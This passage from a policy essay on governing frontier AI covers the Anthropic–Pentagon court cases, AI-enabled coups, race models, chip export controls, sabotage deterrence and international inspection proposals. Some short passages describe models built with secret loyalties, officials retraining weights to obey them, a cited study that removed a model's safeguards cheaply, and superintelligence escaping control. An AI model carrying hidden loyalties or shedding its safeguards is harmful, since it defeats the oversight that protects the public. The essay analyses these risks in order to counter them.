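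Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also found that the government had given Anthropic no proper chance to respond before the penalties and had gone beyond what the law allowed. Anthropic had also shown that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it.

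On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in a separate case about a designation under another law, ruling 2–1 for the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing national-security work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

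The Pentagon has a reasonable concern about relying on a supplier that sets conditions on how its product is used. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital AI supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its product. But the Pentagon could have bought from another company, as Anthropic's lawyer argued in May (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Lin also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, but she objected to the much wider penalties.

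An AI department could give a future administration more power to punish AI developers. Anthropic lost government contracts and said it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but it could keep training and selling models. A department that could suspend a developer's charter could stop it from doing either. But a well-drafted law would give a developer more protection than Anthropic had, by listing the permitted grounds for suspension and requiring a hearing first.

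### Seizing power with AI

People who try to seize power have usually needed help from many others, including soldiers, police and civil servants, some of whom may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of these helpers. They describe three main dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally, someone could build secret loyalties into models that other people trust, or a small group could have sole access to the most powerful capabilities.

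In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, the journalist James Ball (2026) imagines an early stage of such a takeover. Federal agencies match protesters' anonymous accounts with commercial data, and AI personas with months of posting history join the protesters' private chat groups. The scenario is fictional, but mass surveillance was one of the two uses that Anthropic had refused to allow.

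A department in charge of every frontier developer could make a takeover easier, because a president who controlled it could demand special access to models or approve only companies that cooperated. But without government oversight, the head of a company might have sole access instead. Officials who inspect models for secret loyalties would make a company-led coup harder. The risk therefore depends largely on whether the department only regulates AI or also runs it. If it owned the leading models, as it might under a national project, its inspectors would work for the people best placed to misuse those models.

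Davidson and his colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with a coup, having independent experts check them for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions. For example, Congress and the courts might get the same models as the president's staff. These measures would also need protection from the department itself, since officials with access to a model's weights could retrain it to obey them.

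### Which safeguards answer which objection

No single safeguard deals with all these objections, and some of them work against each other.

| Objection | Most useful safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Legal deadlines, with Congress auditing missed ones | Officials may rush a difficult review |
| Pressure on speech | Courts, and a law that limits what officials may test for | A company may quietly comply instead of suing |
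| Regulatory capture | Separate agencies for promotion and regulation | The regulator still depends on the industry for information |
| Turnover | A statute, with fixed and staggered terms for those who decide | A president can cut staff or try to dismiss members |
| One point of failure | A second body with its own right to test models | Higher costs and some duplication |
| Too much executive power | Courts, fixed terms and a ban on the regulator running AI projects | Courts are slow and often defer on national security |

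Separating promotion from regulation is the easiest of these to adopt, because Congress can do it when it creates the department. Britain did it for food in 2000, when it set up an independent Food Standards Agency after the mad cow crisis. An AI department could license developers and investigate accidents, while the Commerce Department continued to promote the industry.

Fixed terms would help limit both turnover and presidential pressure, if the courts enforce them. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, four years before his term ended. But fixed terms make it harder for voters to hold anyone responsible for a regulator's mistakes, which weakens one of the main arguments for a department.

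Courts can protect a company from retaliation, but they are less useful for judging whether a model is dangerous. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Almost every important decision by an AI department would fit that description. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* sensibly proposes that courts defer to officials' expertise but not to a pretext. Judges could look for test results that predate a decision, which would have been a problem for a memo like Michael's.

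Legislative oversight depends heavily on who controls the legislature. Democrats won both chambers in November and will gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026) in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Their leaders have already promised to investigate the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. A Congress led by the president's own party might have been less eager to investigate. Oversight can also be split among too many committees. In 2004 the commission on the September 2001 attacks reported that the Department of Homeland Security answered to at least 88 congressional committees and subcommittees. For AI, one committee in each chamber with technical staff and security clearances would probably work better.

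Congress could also give emergency and routine decisions to different people. A secretary could have the power to order a developer to stop work immediately, much as the NRC's chair can act alone in a nuclear emergency. The order might expire after 30 days unless a commission whose members serve fixed terms voted to extend it, and the developer could challenge it in court before then. A secretary could still use such an order to punish a critic for up to 30 days, but extending it would require the votes of commissioners whom the president could not easily replace.

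## How far a national ministry can reach developers abroad

Even a secretary who could stop every frontier developer in the United States would have no authority over DeepSeek in Hangzhou. A superintelligence that escaped its developer's control could do harm in any country, so strict American rules would protect Americans only if foreign developers were also careful, or too far behind to build a superintelligence. Foreign competition can also weaken the rules, because officials can argue that strict ones would give a rival country the lead. David Sacks has warned about losing the lead to China, and a Chinese official could make the same case in Beijing.

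### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to work out how much safety competing developers would give up. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer precautions.

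After that, only the winner's safety level matters. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time with an AI that always works, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 59.5%, and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so they keep undercutting each other until both reach 0.5, where the added risk of disaster from a further cut would outweigh the better chance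 of winning. Each team still wins half the time, but half of all victories now end in disaster, so its expected payoff has fallen to 0.25.

Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, because neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. For n equally ignorant teams, the equilibrium is s = µ/(en), or total safety if µ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

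| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and so does a higher µ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

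In the model, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. If e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. If e = 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6. The model doesn't cover inspections that confirm a rival is taking its promised precautions, which might well make the race safer.

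The paper does not examine a law that binds only one of the teams, but its payoffs allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose that in the first example a ministry forces the home team to choose total safety, and the foreign team knows this. The foreign team then does best with a safety level of about 0.82. It wins two-thirds of the time, and the overall risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The home team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33, because its AI always works when it wins. So strict domestic rules can be worthwhile even if the rival does not follow them, although the country that adopts them is more likely to lose the race.

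That result depends on strong assumptions. Every team in the model understands the danger correctly, but a real developer that wrongly thinks its system is safe would take fewer precautions than the formulas predict. In the model, the first team to finish also wins everything. If the second could catch up by stealing the winner's system, both would have less to gain from taking risks with safety. Finally, no team in the model thinks a rival's victory would be worse than a disaster, but a government that expects to be conquered might.

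### Is there a race with China?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a contest between the United States and China. The country that starts the race might lose it, the race might lead to war, or AI might escape everyone's control. The 2013 model covers the first and third dangers but not war. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each government might overestimate its own strength. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, which the two countries could fight over even without an AI race.

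They also doubt that China is yet racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and much of the talk of a race comes from American companies and officials. This evidence is fairly weak, because a secret Chinese programme would look much the same from outside. The question still matters for a ministry because American policy could affect both enmity and the number of teams, which the 2013 model treats as fixed. For example, China may decide that it has to join a race if the US government announces one.

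Some Americans, including the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, have argued that a healthy lead would let the United States use some of it for safety. This fits the model's formula, in which a bigger lead brings more precautions. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States finished, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using its lead this way. In the model, a leader uses its advantage for safety because it correctly fears a disaster, but a government that dismisses the danger would not have that reason.

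One recommendation is to do more safety research, even if only one country does it. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that finds a better safety method has good reason to share it. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. An AI ministry could share a safety method in the same way without a treaty, provided the method did not also help the other country build more powerful systems.

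### Using control over companies at home

A ministry's power over domestic companies can extend to some of their work abroad. The United States could regulate Google DeepMind's research in London through its American parent company. It can also restrict what Americans do for foreign companies. In October 2022 it barred them from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence, and some American engineers left their jobs there.

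Security at home affects how quickly foreign rivals advance. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, share the Harris brothers' worry that China could steal American models. A ministry could require developers to guard their weights better, and would not need any other government's agreement. Better security might do more to preserve an American lead than exempting companies from safety rules.

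How much a domestic pause would disadvantage the United States depends on how far behind China is. Wildeford and Delaney put the gap at about six months in April 2025, and Sacks estimated six to nine months in June 2026. Both estimates are too rough to show whether the gap has grown. The Sanders–Casar pause could easily last longer than either, because the department might need one to three years. But Chinese developers might also slow down during an American pause, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs.

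A lag measured in months may also understate the difference in capability. If American developers are now improving their models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, being six months behind means missing as much progress as a year used to bring. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a country that fully automated AI research might leap ahead of a rival that had been only months behind. That possibility makes a small American lead more valuable, but it would also make a stolen model more valuable to China.

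China's government could probably stop its own developers more easily than the US government could. Since 2023 it has required companies to register many public chatbots and pass a security assessment before launch. Chinese courts are also much less likely than American courts to block an official order. If the two governments agreed to slow AI development, the US might find it harder to keep its promise without new legislation.

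### Export controls on chips

The United States already restricts developers in China, mainly through export controls. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules also cover many chips made outside the United States, because nearly every advanced factory relies on American technology.

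The Trump administration loosened the controls before tightening them again. Under a January rule in the Federal Register (2026), officials began to consider licences case by case for chips below a set performance limit. The exporter had to show that the sale would not delay orders from American customers. The rule gave Chinese developers a legal way to get more compute, since they could now buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip that the United States had previously kept from China, under certain conditions.

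Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted chip exports to overseas data centres that rent out significant amounts of compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The restriction also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centre operators have to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

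The bureau now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies building data centres in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

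The Commerce Department's rule on remote access to American superintelligence technology took effect on 19 November, three days after the department filed it, because a 2018 law lets Commerce skip the usual notice and comment period. A new AI department without that exemption would struggle to act as quickly. Control over chip exports is also already divided. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. An AI secretary would have to share decisions with them or persuade Congress to transfer the power to the new department.

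The new rule followed years of smuggling and evasion. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, more than the 1.2 gigawatts planned for OpenAI's flagship campus in Abilene, Texas. Some of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where it first ships goods, while China records where they were made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's.

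This gap includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, so it does not prove smuggling. Nanos and colleagues therefore looked at prices. Servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines, and the price rose sharply in 2026. The researchers put the value of the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more this year. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells this kind of data, and their larger estimate also relies on private sources. Still, the prices are hard to explain unless the servers contain AI chips.

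Despite the controls, a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. An AI department could close this gap through domestic rules, such as requiring data centres to report who is using large amounts of compute.

Export controls have made it harder and more expensive for Chinese developers to get chips, but nobody can observe how far those developers would have come without the controls. If China's lag has stayed at six to nine months, the controls may have stopped China from catching up, or they may have made little difference. In the race model, controls help by widening the leader's lead, but they could also increase enmity. If they raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to make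 superintelligence possible on widely available hardware eventually, so the controls are more useful for delaying developers than for blocking them permanently.

### Access to the home market

A ministry can also require foreign developers to follow its rules if they want local customers. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in the EU even if the developer is based elsewhere. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and order it to withdraw a model. An American company that earns billions in Europe has good reason to obey, and it may find it easier to follow the same safety procedures everywhere.

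In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and brought it back about four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check. These were modest changes to an existing product, whereas a demand to stop training the next model would have cost OpenAI far more than its Italian customers were worth.

Companies can also stay out of a regulated market. Meta declined to release some of its 2024 models in the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation. This kept those models from European customers but did not slow Meta's research in California. Rules on sales also don't cover systems that a developer uses only internally.

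Published weights also limit a ministry's reach. In January 2025, Italy ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, but anyone in the country could still download DeepSeek's published models and run them on another company's computers. A ministry could forbid local cloud companies to host a dangerous model, but that would not remove copies already downloaded or stop the developer from training a stronger model.

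### Threatening to sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that governments could restrain each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the principle that nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. A country that tried to dominate the others with superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded.

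A rival state would start by spying and could then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it might openly hack the data centre or its power supply, and as a last resort bomb the building. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments agree on these steps in advance, so that a limited attack does not turn into a war. It also recommends building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

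Wildeford and Delaney think AI lacks much of what made nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a rival may not know when the work has become dangerous enough to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also focuses on the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress. Sabotage might fail, since a developer can rebuild a data centre or move the work, and it could lead to a much worse conflict. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might decide that attacking an American AI project was too risky.

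Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are wrong to judge their plan by the standard of nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack. Their plan is to stop a project before it becomes a threat, much as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that the saboteur need not be identifiable, because a developer that fears sabotage may hold back even if it doesn't know who would carry it out. They propose fully automated AI research as the main red line and expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *Refining MAIM*, thinks it might take only days or weeks.

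The events of 2026 make this red line look harder to apply. Companies may automate their research gradually, and even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, could not measure the speed-up precisely. A foreign intelligence agency with stolen documents and satellite pictures of data centres would probably be even less certain. It might act too late if it waited for clear proof, or start a war over ordinary research if it acted on suspicion.

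The threat may also be too weak to deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a country loses about as much by stopping its project as it would if a rival wrecked it, so it might keep going and take the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project would be expensive and slow it down, and that a country that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. That is a good argument for expecting delay, but a government that believed superintelligence would make it dominant might accept the expense and delay.

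Real cases suggest that sabotage can delay a programme without ending it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which American and Israeli intelligence reportedly built, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them within months. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz cites North Korea as a country that correctly bet nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear weapons programme. China and the United States are much harder to threaten than Iran was, since both have nuclear weapons.

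Soldiers and intelligence agencies would carry out the sabotage, but an AI ministry could help them judge whether a foreign project was dangerous. It could also make an attack on its own country less likely by showing rivals that domestic developers were staying within agreed limits. Showing this would be easier with outside inspectors, and it would conflict with the secrecy that companies and generals prefer.

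### Countries without a frontier developer

The United States and China can each order their own frontier developers to slow down, so each has something to trade with the other. Most countries have no such developer and therefore much less to trade. Britain is in between because it could impose a strict pause on Google DeepMind, but Google might then move the research to California.

Some countries without a frontier developer control something that developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. This gives the Netherlands more influence over Chinese AI than Canada or Kazakhstan has, although Dutch officials adopted the policy under heavy American pressure. Taiwan has similar influence because it makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it depends on the United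 States for its defence, so it could hardly use that influence against Washington.

Countries that host data centres can supervise what happens inside them. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. A ministry there could also make data-centre operators identify their largest customers and report training runs above a certain size. These rules might help Malaysian companies obtain American licences, which they now need but their American competitors in the country can often avoid. The United States has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion of its November rule, so Malaysia has strong reasons to cooperate even if its ministry disagrees with the policy.

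A smaller country can also pay for safety research. Canada's AI Safety Institute, for example, could publish a better way to detect deception in a model, and developers in California and Hangzhou could both use it. The American and Chinese governments would have little reason to see this as an attempt to win the AI race. The same researchers could test models already on sale and warn hospitals, banks and power companies about weaknesses attackers might exploit.

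None of these measures would let a minister in Ottawa or Astana stop a training run abroad. If developers elsewhere race to build superintelligence, countries like Canada and Kazakhstan share the risk of disaster but have no say in how safe the winner is. They could press for a treaty with inspections, perhaps offering chipmaking equipment or data-centre sites in return for a vote on the rules.

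## International bodies for advice, inspection and enforcement

A treaty with inspections would need an organisation to carry them out, and no existing body has the authority to do this for AI. Governments have set up several international AI bodies since 2024. These can summarise research, compare tests and set principles, but developers can still refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

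### What exists in late 2026

The UN General Assembly created two of these bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who publish a yearly summary of research on AI's risks and benefits. Like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, it describes the evidence without telling governments what to do. It does not cover military AI, and its members can use only what developers publish or agree to share. The United States voted against appointing the members in February 2026, so it is unlikely to press American companies to share more. The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting of governments, companies and researchers, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

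The national AI safety and security institutes formed a network in November 2024. Its first ten members included Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In joint exercises, they run the same tests in several languages, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili. This joint testing makes their results easier to compare, but it does not give any institute access to a laboratory that has refused it.

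The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, has a legally binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the European Union ratified it in May 2026. Governments that join must ensure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, but they have some choice in how to deal with private companies. The convention does not cover national defence and mostly exempts research on systems not yet in use. It therefore probably would not cover a superintelligence that a company kept inside its own laboratory.

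The newest body is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, and President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, mainly for developing countries (China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). WAICO's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Neither report mentions inspections or limits on developers.

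WAICO may appeal most to countries with no frontier developer, which now have little say over AI. President Tokayev of Kazakhstan, who created an AI ministry in 2025, said WAICO could become a leading international institution, according to Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But of the founders named in these reports, only China has developers near the frontier. Kazakhstan's vote will give it little influence over OpenAI, and it is unclear whether it will have much over DeepSeek.

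### One organisation or several

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, draws on the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to consider whether the world would do better with one strong AI organisation or many smaller ones. One organisation has more political weight and can settle conflicts between rules. A poor country can also send diplomats to one set of meetings more easily than to ten. With several organisations, powerful countries can choose the one that suits them. In the 1980s the United States moved talks on intellectual property from the UN's specialised agency to trade negotiations, where it had more leverage over developing countries.

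Their main objections to centralisation are that it can be slow and rigid. The first round of world tariff talks, in 1947, took eight months with about 20 countries, while the round that began in 1986 took more than seven years with over 120. A central body also has to choose between strict rules that few countries will accept and weak rules that most will. If it chooses badly, there may be no other body to take over. The three concluded that a well-designed central organisation could work better than a fragmented system, but that getting stuck with a poor one might be worse than fragmentation.

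International governance of AI has so far been fragmented. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of which predict overlapping institutions rather than a copy of any existing one. Fragmentation does little harm to scientific advice, since separate groups of researchers can check each other's work. But if two organisations kept separate registers to track chips, a shipment could leave one without ever appearing in the other. An inspection system would therefore need a single shared register, even if several bodies used it.

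### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the most popular model for an AI inspection body, and OpenAI's leaders suggested something similar for superintelligence in 2023. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and allow the agency to check. A country first declares its uranium and plutonium and describes every plant that handles them. Each plant then keeps accounts, much as a warehouse does, and the agency compares what should be there with what is there:

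missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and has 108 kg at the end. It should have 110 kg, so 2 kg is missing. Small gaps are normal because measurements are imprecise, but at a large reprocessing plant the errors in a single year can exceed 8 kg, which the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

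Inspectors then visit the plants. They weigh samples, put seals on containers and leave cameras running. In countries that have accepted an additional protocol, they can also visit places the government did not declare, often at 24 hours' notice. They wipe surfaces with cloths to collect microscopic particles. In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium this way in Iran, which had not declared any.

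The agency cannot punish countries itself, but its board of 35 governments can report a country to the UN Security Council for breaking the rules or blocking an inspection. In 1993 North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspicious sites, and the board reported it. The Security Council urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Council then imposed sanctions, but North Korea has not given up its weapons.

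### Where the nuclear comparison works and fails

In an AI version of this system, chips correspond to uranium and plutonium, data centres to reactors, and training runs to enrichment, which turns ordinary uranium into material for a bomb.

| IAEA step | AI version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declare material and plants | Declare chips and data centres | Smugglers have already moved many chips |
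| Account for every kilogram | Track every chip by serial number | Developers can rent chips in another country |
| Inspect plants and take samples | Check what the chips are computing | Permitted and forbidden work use the same chips |
| Report breaches to the Security Council | Report breaches to the Council or a new body | The United States and China can veto action against themselves |

Chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium. Inspectors can count them exactly, and only a few factories make the advanced ones. Large stocks are also concentrated in two countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15%.

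Inspectors first have to know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares physical inspections, which could start immediately if governments let inspectors in, with devices on the chips that report their location. One such device answers a signal from a computer at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 km away. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia was no longer there, though someone would have to check that the owner had not tampered with the device.

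Finding out what a chip has been used for is harder. Enriched uranium leaves particles behind, but a chip looks the same after training a forbidden model. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save snapshots of a model as they train it. Inspectors could later pick two snapshots at random and repeat the training between them on their own chips. If the result differed, the developer had probably lied about the run. The method requires inspectors to know where all the large clusters are, because a developer could save genuine snapshots at one site and train something else at another.

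An agreement might cover more than training. The United Nations briefing *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists safety tests, test results and the use of finished models among the things governments may want to check. There may be no acceptable way to check some of these. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons, because armies would not want foreign inspectors examining their drones. He thinks research now could make other checks cheaper and less likely to expose secrets. The American think tank IFP recommends building one fully verifiable data centre so that inspectors and developers could learn how well the methods work before a treaty depended on them.

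The comparison with uranium no longer holds once a model exists, because anyone with the weights can copy them. Hatz notes that nuclear technology has no direct equivalent. Gomes adds that people can run smaller published models on home computers, and cites a 2024 study in which researchers removed a commercial model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. He still wants a body similar to the IAEA, combined with safeguards built into the chips. Such a body could limit new training runs, but could do little about models already in circulation.

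Hatz also lists political differences. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies lead in AI. The destruction of Hiroshima in 1945 showed what a nuclear bomb could do, but governments still disagree about the dangers of AI. She argues the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows which nuclear policies would fail for AI. One study in her review concludes that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear treaties, provided governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

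The IAEA model has another problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five countries, including the United States and China, to keep their nuclear weapons, and those countries choose which of their civilian plants to open to inspectors. The IAEA has therefore never had to stop the United States or China from doing anything, whereas an AI inspection body would have to start with them.

### A draft agreement to halt development

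*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out the text of an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the most advanced AI development, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not ready to accept it, but want a text ready in case that changes. They define superintelligence narrowly, as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can test for this safely, the agreement limits compute instead.

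Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times the upper limit. Companies could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The coalition could make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

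Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a declared site. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. One H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second, so 16 of them at full speed would perform 10²² operations in a week but need two years to perform 10²⁴. A small undeclared cluster could therefore do little by itself. Hundreds of them working together over the internet might do much more, so the agreement also bans research on ways to train models across such clusters.

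Governments would update their lists of clusters every 90 days and announce any movement of chips two weeks ahead. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors confirmed its destruction, which would stop a country from writing off good chips and hiding them. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to agree in writing to any run that needed approval. They would check that the developer was using only training methods from an approved list.

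The most controversial part of the agreement is probably its ban on research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. The ban is included because such research lets developers do more with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, could produce what takes 10²⁴ today. To enforce the ban, the coalition would interview researchers who had worked in these fields, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, which is few enough to track.

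The paper concedes that a few people developing a new method on ordinary computers would be much harder to find. American courts might also object to limits on what scientists may publish. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law on nuclear secrets violates free speech.

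If a member suspected that another was hiding a project, it could ask for a "challenge inspection". The other country would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Employees who reported violations could get asylum abroad. If a country kept going, members could use sanctions, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues also rely on the threat of sabotage, but under this proposal members would promise in advance not to retaliate. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after foreign missiles had hit its territory.

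### Plan A

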